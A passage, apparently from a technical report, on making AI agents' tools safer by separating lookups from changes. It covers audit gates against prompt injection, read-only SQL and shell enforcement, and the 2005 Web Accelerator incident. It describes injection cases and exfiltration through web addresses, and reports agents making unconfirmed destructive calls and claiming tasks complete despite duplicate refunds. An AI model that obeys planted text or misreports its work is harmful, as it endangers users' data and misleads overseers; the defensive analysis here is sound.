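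### Letting lookups skip an audit

An automatic gate can block calls an attacker planted, but it will also block some calls the task needs. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) measured how many of these false alarms disappear when lookups skip the gate.

The gate in this experiment is ordinary code that compares every tool call with a plan. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes down which tools the task should need, any limits on their arguments and sometimes an order. A prompt injection can't add anything to the plan, because the model that writes it isn't given the content the agent later reads.

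In one task, a user asks who else is coming to a networking event and what their email addresses are. The plan lists only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains a planted instruction to email an outside address, and the agent tries to follow it. The audit blocks the call to send_email because that tool is not in the plan.

The tasks come from AgentDojo, the collection that Lilienthal and Hong also used. Shavit sorted its 69 tools by hand before running the experiment.

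| Class | Tools | Example | Under the read-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local read | 44 | read_channel_messages | Skips the audit |
| External read | 1 | get_webpage | Audited |
| Write or outward action | 24 | send_email | Audited |

Shavit then applied the audit to stored logs of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. The logs cover 97 tasks without an attack and 629 runs with planted text. The results below are for the 76 tasks that Shavit did not use when designing the audit. Without the audit, 45.7% of the attacks on these tasks succeeded.

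| What the audit checks | Do local reads skip it? | Harmless calls flagged | Harmless tasks with a flag | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | No | 10.1% | 16.2% | 9.6% |
| Tools | Yes | 3.4% | 8.8% | 9.6% |
| Tools and arguments | No | 17.3% | 32.9% | 4.3% |
| Tools and arguments | Yes | 9.7% | 25.4% | 4.3% |
| Tools, arguments and order | No | 25.0% | 40.4% | 2.0% |
| Tools, arguments and order | Yes | 13.9% | 31.6% | 2.0% |

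The rule removed between 44% and 66% of the false alarms on individual calls, and attack success stayed the same in all three versions. The second result is weaker than it looks, because the last column counts an attack as stopped if the audit flags its first malicious call *other than a local read*, so letting local reads through could hardly change it. Shavit adopted this measure after seeing the results and also reports a stricter one, based on the first malicious call of any kind. By that measure, the rule raises attack success from 5.5% to 13.4% when the audit checks tools and arguments, because some attacks begin with a search of the user's email.

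In the experiment, Shavit identified a malicious write or external read in all but two of the successful attacks on the 76 tasks, so the audit had a chance to catch them. The rule would not stop an attack that caused harm only through local reads.

Shavit also tried letting get_webpage skip the strictest version of the audit. The attack success rate rose from 2.0% to 5.8%, because an agent can send data out in the address of a page it requests. A shop that copied the rule would need to keep web lookups separate from lookups in its own database.

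With the audit of tools and arguments, the rule reduced the share of harmless tasks blocked outright from 16.2% to 8.8%. This doesn't show how many more tasks an agent would complete under the rule, because Shavit used stored logs, in which the agent can't react to a blocked call, and so had to count every blocked task as a failure. A live agent might have found another way to finish some of the blocked tasks, or another way to carry out the attack.

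The model is also old. In a small live trial with the newer GPT-5.2, the planted text reached the agent in all 20 attacked runs, but the agent never followed it. The reduction in false alarms probably carries over to newer agents better than the attack figures do, because a plan written in advance will still miss some of the lookups a task needs.

### Choosing the tools in advance

AgentDojo (2024) includes a simpler defence, a tool filter. A language model picks the relevant tools based on the task description, and the agent receives only those. The filter does not distinguish between tools that read state and tools that change it. For a task that needs only calendar lookups, it removes send_email, but also the tools for looking up information in the user's bank account.

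When Shavit rescored AgentDojo's published GPT-4o runs on the same 76 tasks, attacks succeeded in 6.5% of runs with the filter. Without an attack, the agent completed 69.7% of the tasks, slightly more than the 67.1% it completed with no defence. These were full runs, so they are better evidence about task success than the replayed logs. They also suggest that most of the protection comes from withholding tools the task doesn't need. The read-only rule helps by making a strict audit less of a nuisance.

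A filter of this kind can't account for needs that arise during the task. If a user writes "do what my landlord's email asks", nobody can tell which tools are relevant until the agent has opened the email. Shavit's plans had the same weakness, and at least 15% of the harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan left out. A filter also can't stop an attack that uses the tools the task requires. When a customer asks for a refund, the support agent needs issue_refund, and an attacker could plant a delivery note to try to change the amount. Limits on arguments help only if the request includes the right value, and 61% of the steps in Shavit's plans left the arguments open.

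*CapLite* (2026), a defence designed for small models, handles reads and writes differently to get around part of this problem. A model that has seen only the user's request first commits to a list of calls, leaving placeholders for details it doesn't know yet. The agent then makes up to ten read-only calls and can adapt each one to what it has just read. Planted text may misdirect these reads, but it can't add a write to the list or reorder the writes. If an important value, such as a recipient, appears only in something the agent read, CapLite asks the user to confirm it. CapLite would still fail on the landlord's email, because the right write is unknown when the model makes the list.

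CapLite decides which tools are read-only from the first verbs in their names and descriptions, such as "get" or "search", and refuses any tool it can't classify. Developers don't have to label their tools, but CapLite could classify a badly named tool as read-only even though it changes something.

### Blocking changes that nobody can undo

Another way to reduce needless blocking is to let lookups through and stop only the changes that are hard to reverse. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a gate of this kind in *POLAR*. Their full design also includes a router, a language model that sorts requests by whether they need no tools, only lookups, or a change. The first two groups skip the gate, so a cancellation that the router mistook for a lookup would run unchecked. Kang and colleagues left the router out of their experiments, so the harm from such mistakes is unknown.

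The tested gate recognises read-only tools from their metadata and scores every other call between 0 and 1 for how well someone could undo it. For each domain, a person lists which tools reverse which and gives each entry a confidence. If undoing a change involves a loss, such as a fee, the score is the confidence multiplied by one minus the loss. An entry with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Anything that reaches the outside world, such as an email, scores 0. The gate refuses any call that scores below 0.80 and replaces the agent's message with a fixed refusal.

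Kang and colleagues ran six models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with 150 attempts per model in each domain. The table shows how the gate changed the average reward, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Airline reward without the gate | Change, airline | Change, retail | Change, telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-9B | 0.277 | +0.110 | −0.033 | −0.053 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.291 | +0.182 | +0.029 | +0.053 |
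| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 | +0.111 | −0.100 | +0.038 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.370 | +0.109 | −0.026 | 0.000 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.527 | −0.073 | −0.242 | +0.020 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 | −0.119 | −0.209 | −0.060 |

The reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, the gate helped the four weaker models and hurt the two stronger ones. On retail tasks, it cut gpt-oss-120B's reward by more than half, from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate blocked 150 calls by that model to return delivered items and 103 to exchange them. Customers often make these requests, and the gate would block refunds for the same reason in a shop that adopted it.

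The scores also probably did not cause the gains. In one variant, Kang and colleagues set the gate to accept only exact reversals. The airline list contained none, so the gate blocked almost every change. Qwen3-8B still gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full list in the same set of tests. A weak agent may do better when it can change almost nothing, probably because some tasks are best handled by leaving the booking unchanged. This supports restricting weak agents to reading, but not ranking changes by how reversible they are.

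Reward also doesn't measure harm. Nobody checked which of the gate's 1,745 refusals prevented a mistake and which stopped a legitimate request. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks the user for consent instead of refusing, which is closer to how most clients work. They withheld its results because their records conflicted.

### Teaching small models to ask first

A gate is necessary because the model may make a serious change without asking first. Kovalenko and Redchych used EffectWorld and the four effect types described earlier (pure, read, write and destructive) to measure how often small models fail to ask.

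The main part of EffectWorld is a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, calendar, email and tasks. A program generates each task with its starting data, the conditions that must hold at the end and a reference solution. The model talks to a scripted user, who supplies missing details and confirms proposals. A checker then replays the model's calls on a fresh copy of the data. To pass, the model must meet the goal, include any required facts in its answer and change nothing else. It must also follow three rules based on the effect types: confirm destructive calls, read before writing, and never repeat a write that isn't idempotent. The checker uses the tools' declared effects, so no human or language model has to judge the result.

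The main model was Qwen3-4B, an open model small enough to run on modest hardware. Although it was instructed to confirm before any irreversible action, it made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 tasks. It asked before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email. For a model of this size, a written instruction cannot reliably replace a gate that blocks unconfirmed calls.

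Kovalenko and Redchych trained the model further on correct solutions to office tasks, mixed with public examples of tool use. On new tasks of the same kinds, the success rate rose from 53% to 99%, and the first trained version made no unconfirmed destructive calls. On a harder set with unfamiliar kinds of tasks and distracting extra tools, the success rate rose from 52% to 81%, and breaches of the three rules fell from 0.15 to 0.003 per task.

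The habit of asking did not carry over well to tools that did not appear in training. The final part of EffectWorld is an online shop with 17 such tools.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Shopping tasks completed | Unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds in 547 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.4% | 7 |
| Trained, original public data | 79.0% | 37 |
| Trained, cleaned public data | 82.6% | 24 |
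| Trained, effects shown and some tools renamed | 83.9% | 19 |

Training improved the model's shopping but made it less likely to ask before spending money. The trained models also tended to skip the lookup before changing a delivery address, and their success on those tasks fell from 88% to between 38% and 45%. Three other small models showed the same pattern, going from one or two unconfirmed calls each before training to 45, 6 and 39 afterwards. However, they had completed only 8% to 14% of shopping tasks before training, so they had fewer opportunities to make unconfirmed calls.

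One explanation is that the model learned to ask before calling particular office tools rather than before destructive calls in general. It could not learn the general rule from labels, because it saw each tool's name, description and arguments but not its effect type. For the version in the last row, Kovalenko and Redchych added each tool's effect and idempotence to its description. Unconfirmed calls fell from 24 to 19, a difference that is not statistically significant. Success on purchases, which requires a confirmation first, rose from 32% to 50%.

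Even this small effect may not come from the labels. The same version also renamed the office tools in a third of the office examples, so that the model would rely less on names, and nobody tested the two changes separately. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may make better use of a label. But there is little evidence that a small model will act on the word "destructive" in a tool's description.

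### When agents repeat a write

An agent can safely repeat a lookup that times out, but not a refund that may already have gone through. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested whether agents handle this difference correctly. The experiments used nine recent models and six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets. Li made selected calls fail in controlled ways and kept a ledger of what each service did. The results below are for the six strongest models, which include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Li instructed these models to make every action happen exactly once.

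| What happened to the write | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | A timeout | 0.5% |
| It took effect, but the server reported a failure | An error | 8% |
| It was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later | A timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

When the models could check, they usually looked up the record after a timeout before trying again. This almost always prevented a duplicate if the write had already taken effect. Two weaker models duplicated the write in 18% of runs where only the reply was lost.

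The 56% and 74% figures have different causes. In the 56% case, the agent looked for the record, found nothing, and sent the request again before the first one arrived. In the 74% case, the agent saw an ordinary success and had no reason to try again, so the duplicate came from the network.

Li proves that checking cannot solve this second problem unless the delay has a known limit. Suppose a refund request times out. It may have been lost, or it may take effect in ten minutes, and until then every lookup returns the same result in both cases. To guarantee the refund within five minutes even if the request was lost, an agent must send it again. It will then also resend a request that is merely slow, and the customer will receive the money twice. Waiting works when delays are short and predictable, but when they ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited up to an hour before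 checking still allowed duplicates in 16% of runs.

Having a lookup available sometimes led agents to duplicate more writes. When a write was not idempotent and the agent could check it with an up-to-date lookup, the strongest models duplicated it in 28% of the runs where it had taken effect or would do so later. The figure was 13% for writes that the agent had no way to look up. Agents without a lookup usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened, while agents with one trusted it even though it could not show a request still on its way.

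The models showed no sign of taking more care when a mistake would be permanent. They repeated irreversible writes, such as emails, without checking in 9.6% of runs and reversible ones in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a shop that relied on its agent's final message would miss most double refunds.

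The most effective remedy was to make more tools accept idempotency keys, identifiers that let a service recognise a repeated request. At first, only the billing service and one social platform accepted them. When Li extended support to every write that needed a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs with a fault, and the duplicate rate across four models fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left the key off its first attempt or made up a new one for the second. Software that assigns the key itself and reuses it for every retry would avoid both mistakes.

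When software silently repeated every call that timed out or returned a server error, the share of runs in which each action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

### The missing comparison of split and bundled tools

None of these experiments varied how the tools separate reading from changing state. There seems to be no published test that gives the same agent the same operations once through separate tools for lookups and changes and once through tools that combine them, though several recent studies come close.

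*MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (2026) varies how many tools an MCP server uses to present its operations. Moderate merging worked best for nearly all models. Going from four or more specialised tools to about two broad ones raised argument accuracy from 0.20 to 0.40. Merging everything into a single tool reduced task completion to 0.36 and raised the share of runs in which the model called no tool from 10.2% to 28.2%. This is some evidence against using a single tool for everything. But the comparison concerns the number of tools, and it measures task completion and argument accuracy, not whether agents change things by mistake.

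*Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compares agents that have a command shell, a catalogue of typed tools, or both, while keeping the model and tasks the same. A shell can read and change almost anything through one tool, whereas a catalogue can put reading and changing in separate tools. But a catalogue also limits the agent to functions the developer has approved, so a difference in results between shell and catalogue would not show how much the separation contributed. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) keeps the underlying service fixed as well and varies the information in the interface, including whether a tool's side effects are described. This could help answer the question about labels that EffectWorld left open, but describing a tool's side effects is different from splitting the tool into read-only and state-changing versions.

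A direct test could compare two versions of the support agent, one with its six tools and one with a single tool whose argument selects the operation. Both would need the same model, customers and wording, and a ledger like Li's to record every change. Running both without a gate would show whether separate names alone prevent mistaken changes. Repeating the runs with a gate that checks only tool names would show how many approvals the split avoids.

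## Tools that read and write at once

If a tool can both look up data and change it, a gate that checks only the tool's name has to treat both kinds of call the same way. Tools combine the two for three reasons, and each needs a different redesign.

| Why the tool is mixed | Example | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Reading has a built-in effect | Opening a message marks it as read | A lookup that leaves the mark alone, and a separate tool that sets it |
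| The arguments decide | A database tool runs any command it receives | A query tool whose login cannot write, and a separate tool for changes |
| A default adds a second effect | Replacing an image also deletes the old one | A default that keeps the old image, and a separate tool for deleting |

### Reads with a built-in effect

Taking the next job from a queue works like the pop operation on a stack. Suppose the shop's support agent receives customers' messages through a tool called take_next_message, which returns the oldest message and removes it from the queue. If the agent calls this tool only to see how busy the queue is, it takes a message away from the staff. The shop could replace the tool with list_waiting_messages, which is read-only, and claim_message, which assigns one message to the agent. If the agent crashes before replying, the claim can expire and the message becomes available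 again.

Email has the same problem. Bicking (2005) complained in *Google at it again* that he had seen no reasonable way to handle it on the web, because opening a message should work like following a link but also mark the message as read. Marking it does little harm when a person opens the message, since they have now seen it. But if the shop's staff rely on unread status to find emails that still need a reply, an agent that opens 30 unread emails to find an order number will hide all 30 from them. A get_message tool that doesn't change the read status would avoid this, and the agent could use a separate mark_as_read tool for emails it has dealt with.

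A get-or-create tool returns the record that matches a name or address and creates one if there is none. This is convenient for programmers because the caller always receives a record. But if an agent mistypes a customer's email address, the tool creates an empty account, and the agent may tell the customer that they have never ordered anything. A plain find_customer tool would return "not found", which gives the agent a reason to check the address.

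### The Google Web Accelerator

Software that reads automatically was triggering changes long before AI agents existed. In May 2005, Google released the Web Accelerator, a free program that made web pages load faster, partly by fetching pages before the user clicked on them. Following a link sends a GET request, which HTTP defines as safe, so fetching links early should have been harmless. But many websites used ordinary links for actions such as "delete this", so the program could trigger those actions without a click.

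Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005) is a first-hand account from the company behind Backpack, an online organiser. After several users reported that their pages were disappearing, the company traced the problem to the accelerator, which was requesting the address behind every link, including the delete links. Code in Backpack's pages showed an "Are you sure?" prompt when someone clicked a delete link, but the accelerator requested the address directly, so the prompt never appeared. The company then changed its servers to refuse any request marked as a prefetch.

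Readers added their own cases in the comments. One had lost sales leads from a company database, and another could not stay logged in to his webmail because the accelerator kept following the "sign out" link. A third had built a system that locked a record whenever someone opened it for editing, and realised that the accelerator would lock everything. *Google speed bump draws scorn* (2005), a News.com report, also reported that the program could delete pages.

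The damage is better established than its exact cause. One commenter tried the accelerator on pages with delete links and lost nothing, while another found that it fetched an ordinary link only after the mouse had rested on it for about half a second. A third suspected that Google had shown some users copies of other people's pages and that those users had then clicked "delete" themselves. Google admitted showing people the wrong copies of some pages, but the webmail user's experience is hard to explain that way, and Backpack's makers had investigated their own case before they blamed prefetching.

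Within days, Google stopped offering the program for download, citing a lack of capacity, according to MediaPost's *Google Puts Brakes on Accelerator* (2005). When the accelerator returned in October, Google explained on its help page that the program fetched only links that "should have no side effects", which in practice meant skipping encrypted pages and any address containing a question mark (quoted in Deaton's *Google Web Accelerator*, 2005). Google was now using the form of an address to guess whether a link was safe, so the program would have skipped a link ending in "?delete=12" but not one ending in "/12/delete".

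Developers disagreed about who was at fault. Tauber (2005), in *an http lesson from google*, hoped the episode would teach them not to use GET where they should use POST. David Heinemeier Hansson, a programmer at Backpack's company, replied to similar criticism that the standard said only that GET "SHOULD NOT" do more than retrieve, and that developers had relied on login pages to keep automated programs out. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, first defended this practice, then changed his mind the same day. He had learned that a malicious website could make a logged-in visitor's browser request the dangerous links, so a login page was poor protection even without the accelerator. (He later added that switching to POST would not stop that attack either.)

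Like an MCP client that skips prompts for read-only tools, the accelerator relied on a label (in its case, GET) without access to the code behind it. The web server can't check the label either, according to MDN, because only the application's code determines what a GET request does. Backpack's confirmation step failed because it ran in the browser, and the accelerator's requests bypassed the confirmation. A confirmation step on Backpack's server would have stopped the deletions.

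Some GET requests still store data. The database company MotherDuck, for example, invites AI agents to send feedback on its documentation by GET, and asks them to get the user's confirmation first. An agent could send this feedback with a tool for fetching web pages. If the client treats that tool as read-only and runs it without asking for approval, the user will be asked to confirm only if the model follows MotherDuck's request.

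### When the arguments decide

Some tools read or write depending on the arguments the agent passes. The simplest, like the merged tools that some providers offer, have a "method" argument with a few fixed values. The coding agent Kiro has a tool of this kind, called "session", for its own settings. According to Kiro's *Built-in tools*, the list and get operations read the settings, and set and reset change them. Kiro always asks the user to confirm before set and reset. A gate can do this reliably because it only has to compare the argument with four known words.

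It is much harder when the argument is free text. Aerospike, another database company, has an MCP server with 23 tools, two of which pass along database commands that can either read or write. Aerospike's *MCP access profiles* explains that the server's read-only profile has to leave out both tools because it checks only tool names. An agent with this profile keeps 11 tools and loses any harmless lookups it could have made through those two. Aerospike describes the profile as a guardrail against accidents and tells users who need a real boundary to restrict the database account instead.

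Developers can leave out a tool that both reads and writes if the agent rarely needs it, but many agents do most of their work through one, such as a database query tool or a shell.

### Three ways to keep a SQL tool read-only

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most databases. A SELECT command retrieves data, while INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE change it. If the shop gave its agent a tool named run_sql, the agent could look up the status of order 5012 like this:

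`SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = 5012`

It could also cancel the order through the same tool:

`UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE id = 5012`

A SQL tool lets an agent answer questions that no one planned for, such as which products customers returned most often last month. A developer who wants to keep this ability but prevent changes has three options.

| Method | How it stops the UPDATE | What it relies on |
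|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the text | The MCP server recognises the command as a change and refuses to pass it on | Rules that recognise everything that could change data |
| Read-only transaction | The MCP server tells the database to accept only reads for now, and the database returns an error | The read-only setting staying in force |
| Role without write permission | The database refuses because this login may not change the table | An administrator granting the right permissions |

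Inspecting the text takes more than searching for the word UPDATE. SQL has many commands, databases add their own, and even a SELECT can call a function that does more than read. In effect, the MCP server has to interpret SQL itself, and its interpretation has to match the database's for every text an agent might send.

The second method uses the database to block writes. A transaction is a group of commands that the database treats as a unit, and a program can start one as read-only. This is an improvement because the database can identify exactly what each command does. However, the login behind the connection still has permission to write, and only a temporary setting prevents it from doing so.

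Both methods have failed in practice. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) reports a way around the read-only restriction in Anthropic's reference server for the PostgreSQL database. Draxlr's *MCP Servers for SQL* cites a researcher who found such flaws in 14 SQL servers in 2026.

A database role is the identity under which a program logs in, together with its permissions. If the role can read the orders table but not change it, the database rejects every attempt to change that table. It checks the permission when it carries out the command, after working out what the command does, so it makes no difference how an agent phrases the command or whether the agent copied it from a prompt injection. This also makes the tool a query in the strict sense used in the proof, which requires that no possible argument change the state, whereas the other two methods try to catch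 the arguments that would change it.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reached the same conclusion about its own MCP server for PostgreSQL. In September 2026 it announced a flaw in the server that could let an outsider change data by planting SQL in content that a user submits. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) attributes the flaw to "an incomplete list of disallowed inputs". AWS corrected the list in version 1.1.7, but it describes a dedicated database role with minimal permissions as the strongest control, because the database then enforces the limit "regardless of what SQL reaches it". It recommends keeping the list as well, so that a command has to get past both.

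For read-only use, AWS advises giving the role permission to connect, to use the relevant schemas (named groups of tables) and to run SELECT. It also advises making the role's transactions read-only by default. The server should never log in as an administrator, since administrators can read stored credentials and cut off other users. Restricting the role can also fail if someone grants it too many permissions. PostgreSQL also lets a developer write functions that run with the function owner's permissions instead of the caller's, so an administrator has to check which of these the role may call.

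Developers can combine all three methods. *pgmcp* (2026), a server that helps database administrators investigate problems, uses a role without write permission, wraps every command in a read-only transaction with a time limit, and rejects any text that isn't a single SELECT, EXPLAIN or SHOW command. The role alone would prevent changes, but the other methods are still useful. For example, the time limit stops an agent's badly written query from slowing the database down for everyone else, which the role would not.

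### Tiger Data and other read-only connections

Tiger Data, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, combines a switch for agents with a restriction inside the database. Its *Best practices for AI agents* describes three settings for read-only mode: "all" protects every database service, "prod" protects only those tagged as production, which real customers depend on, and "off" protects none. The company suggests "prod" for most work with agents, so an agent can experiment on a development database but not on the live one.

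The mode blocks the MCP tools that create, resize or otherwise alter a service, some of which cost money. It also makes the SQL connection read-only, so the database rejects any write. This restriction is stronger than an ordinary read-only transaction because nothing the agent sends in the session can turn it off.

Tiger Data still recommends adding a separate read-only role, because a read-only credential applies however the agent connects. The mode is a setting in Tiger Data's own tools, and an agent that can run shell commands could presumably change it. A new read-only role starts without access to any tables, so every query fails until someone grants access. That can be annoying, but an administrator who forgets a step will find out from an error message rather than from missing data.

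Google's hosted version of PostgreSQL has a similar restriction. Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions* explains that a session set to "on" can go back to "off", but a session set to "locked" stays read-only until it ends. An administrator can also apply the lock to all of a particular user's future connections, so it works much like a role. The lock blocks any function that the shop's developers have written in one of the database's procedural languages, even one that only calculates a total. The administrator can exempt certain functions, but has to judge whether each one counts as read-only.

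MotherDuck splits its SQL tool in two, with query for reading and query_rw for reading and writing. MotherDuck's *Restricting to read-only access* explains how users can block query_rw in clients such as Claude and ChatGPT. This takes a few clicks, but only the client enforces the block. To enforce read-only access on the server, the user can connect with a token for a read replica, a copy of the database that rejects all writes. The copy may be a few minutes out of date, so a support agent using it might tell a customer that an order is still waiting when it has just shipped. MotherDuck also warns that restricting SQL does not restrict the server's other tools, some of which share or delete things.

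The best redesign for the shop's run_sql tool is therefore to split it and give each half its own login. The reading half would log in with a role that can only run SELECT, so the database would enforce its readOnlyHint. The writing half would need approval for every call. The shop might not need a writing half, since change_address, cancel_order and issue_refund already cover the changes it wants its agent to make.

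### Read-only shell commands

A shell runs commands that a user or an agent types as text, such as `ls` to list files or `rm` to delete them. Coding agents use the shell constantly, so asking the user to approve every command would be tiring. Approving the shell as a whole, however, would also permit deletions. Many clients therefore classify each command as read-only or state-changing.

Kiro has a setting called autoAllowReadonly, which is off by default. When a user turns it on, Kiro runs commands it recognises as read-only without asking. The setting doesn't restrict other commands, so turning it on does not make the shell read-only. Users can also write their own lists of allowed and denied commands, and Kiro checks the denied list first. Another setting, denyByDefault, makes Kiro refuse any command it would otherwise ask about.

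Kiro's documentation gives an example configuration for Git, a program that records versions of code. It allows `git status` and `git fetch`, denies `git commit .*` and `git push .*`, where `.*` stands for any further text, and turns on `autoAllowReadonly`.

| Command | What it does | Kiro's response | With denyByDefault |
|---|---|---|---|
| git status | Shows which files have changed | Runs it | Runs it |
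| ls | Lists files | Runs it, if Kiro recognises it as read-only | The same |
| npm install | Downloads and installs packages | Asks the user | Refuses |
| git push origin main | Sends new versions to a shared repository | Refuses | Refuses |

The example also shows how easily a list of dangerous commands can miss one. Taken literally, the pattern "git push .\*" requires a space after "push", so it does not match the shortest form of the command, "git push". Kiro would ask the user about it, as it does with any command it can't classify. If Kiro instead ran everything not on the denied list, it would push the code to the shared repository.

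The main reason to prefer a list of safe commands is that a gap in it causes an unnecessary prompt, while a gap in a list of dangerous commands lets a change through without one. Both kinds of list will have gaps. If an agent runs 150 commands that only read and 50 that change something, and each list misses a tenth of the commands it should contain, the safe list causes 15 unnecessary prompts and the dangerous list lets 5 changes through.

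| List | Prompts for reads | Prompts for changes | Changes that run unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe commands run, all others need approval | 15 | 50 | 0 |
| Dangerous commands need approval, all others run | 0 | 45 | 5 |

The safe list shows the user 20 more prompts and stops five more changes. People also keep inventing new commands, and a newly installed program needs approval until someone adds it to the list, just as Google Cloud's deny rule blocks an unlabelled tool.

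A list of safe commands can let a harmful one through if an entry is too broad. The `find` command searches for files, but one of its options deletes the files it finds. A shell can also send the output of a harmless command into a file, overwriting what was there. The classifier therefore has to check the whole line, not just its first word. Kiro matches each of the user's patterns against the complete command, so "git status" on the allowed list permits only that exact command.

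Developers can reduce the problem by moving common lookups out of the shell. Kiro has separate tools for reading files, finding them by name and searching their contents, and its documentation directs the agent to use these instead of the equivalent shell commands. The more an agent reads through such tools, the less it matters if the shell needs approval for everything else.

The shell's counterpart to the database role is an operating-system account that has no permission to alter the user's files, or a sandbox that blocks writing. If the agent's commands run under either one, a misclassified command fails. This suits an agent that reviews code, but an agent that edits code or builds a program from it has to write files, so most coding agents will need classification as well.

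### Second effects hidden in a default

An optional argument's default, the value a tool uses when the caller doesn't give one, can add an effect that nobody asked for. In *AI Agents on Client Sites*, Dubey (2026) describes a case at his own company, Wbcom Designs, which builds and runs websites. On 29 November 2026, an agent used one of the company's publishing tools to set new featured images on ten blog posts. By default, the tool also deleted the old images. The posts still used those images as banners in the text, so all ten had broken pictures.

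This is the owner's account of his own mistake, in a post that also promotes his company's way of working, and there seems to be no independent report. The mechanism is plausible, though, and an approval step could easily have missed the deletion. Dubey points out that someone who approves a plan to "replace the featured image" also approves the deletion, which the plan doesn't mention and the person has no way of knowing about. Labelling the tool as state-changing would not have helped much either, because the user would have seen a prompt and approved the replacement.

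Wbcom Designs now wants its tools to preview a change before making it, refuse a call when the right action is unclear, and never delete anything by default. Under these rules, a call that sets a new image would leave the old one in place, and deleting the old one would take a separate, deliberate step. A separate deletion tool could also check whether any post still uses the image, which an agent working on one post at a time is unlikely to do.

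The shop could make the same mistake with cancel_order. Suppose the tool has an argument named refund_customer, which defaults to true. An employee who approves "cancel_order, 5012" has also approved a payment that does not appear on the screen. If the agent then calls issue_refund, as it would after any other cancellation, the customer receives the money twice. The shop could remove the argument, so that refunds go only through issue_refund. If it wants to keep the shortcut, it should make the argument required, so that the agent has to write "true" to issue a refund and the employee can see it.

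### Operations that have to stay whole

Splitting a tool is not always an improvement. To claim a message from the queue, an agent checks that nobody else has it, which is a read, and then assigns it to itself, which is a write. If the shop split these steps into separate tools, two agents could both check message 31, find it free, and assign it to themselves. The customer would get two replies and possibly two refunds. Claiming a message therefore has to be atomic, meaning it happens completely or not at all and nobody else can act in the middle of it.

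Get-or-create has a similar problem. If a new customer sends two emails and two agents handle them at the same time, each may search for the customer, find nothing and create an account. The split version recommended earlier is safe only if create_customer rejects an address that already has an account, so the write tool still has to check for an existing account.

A version check solves many of these cases without a fully merged tool, but it works poorly when many callers compete for the same item. Suppose ten agents look at the queue at once and all try to claim the oldest message. One succeeds, and the other nine look again and all try for the next message. If this continues until every agent has a message, the ten agents will make 10 + 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 55 attempts. With a single tool that finds and claims the next free message, they would need only ten.

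A tool that must both read and write should count as state-changing, with readOnlyHint set to false, and any gate should cover the whole call. A gate between the read and the write would reopen the gap that the combined tool was meant to close. *postgresql-mcp*, a small server for PostgreSQL databases, follows this approach. One of its tools runs several SQL commands as a single atomic transaction, and the server disables that tool entirely in read-only mode, even though an agent could use it for a group of reads.

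Requiring approval for the whole call makes the approver's job harder, because the tool reads only after the call is approved. An employee who approves "claim the next message" doesn't know which message it will be. For a more serious action, the agent should put the conditions in the call. An employee can sensibly approve an order for 20 replacement lamps "if the price is still below £15 each", because the tool checks the price when it places the order.

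The extra approvals need not be a great burden. If the shop keeps list_waiting_messages next to the claiming tool, an agent that only needs to read messages can do so without claiming any. The shop can also let claims run without approval, since a claim is easy to release, and the label would still be accurate.

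## Harm that read-only access still allows

Suppose the shop gives its agent only lookup tools and runs them under a database role that cannot write. The agent's calls can no longer change an order, but they can still lead to harm in four ways that a gate on state-changing tools won't stop.

| Way | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| A request carries data out | The agent fetches a web page whose address contains a customer's phone number |
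| Planted text steers a later call | The agent reads a delivery note with hidden instructions and looks up a stranger's orders |
| A readable file contains a credential | The agent finds a password that allows changes to orders |
| Lookups overload a system or run up a bill | A badly written query slows the order database for everyone |

The first two mainly threaten confidentiality, which the proof about read-only agents does not cover. The third can restore the agent's ability to make changes.

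### Web addresses that carry data out

To fetch a web page, an agent sends the website the page's full address, which can contain almost any text. Websites commonly log these addresses. If an attacker gets the agent to add a customer's phone number to an address on the attacker's own site, the number will appear in the log, whether or not the page exists. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that the user may never notice, because the request can happen in the background when the agent loads an image or previews a link.

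HTTP defines a request that only asks for a page as safe, so a client that runs every read-only tool without asking the user for approval would send the request unchecked.

A list of trusted websites is only a partial solution. OpenAI notes that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request to a trusted address can end at an attacker's. A trusted site may also store what it receives. *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* by Willison, the programmer who coined "prompt injection", includes a January 2026 case involving the email assistant Superhuman, which let messages load images from a Google address that also hosts online forms. Those forms can store data sent by GET, so an attacker could use one to collect the contents of a user's emails. Superhuman has since fixed the problem.

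### The lethal trifecta

An attacker who wants data from an agent first has to get instructions to it. Email makes this easy, because anyone who knows the user's address can send text for the agent to read. The model receives the user's request and tool results as one sequence of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the attacker's.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

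- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning anything an attacker could have written
- a way to communicate with the outside world

This kind of theft works only if there is data to steal, the attacker can reach the agent, and the data can get out.

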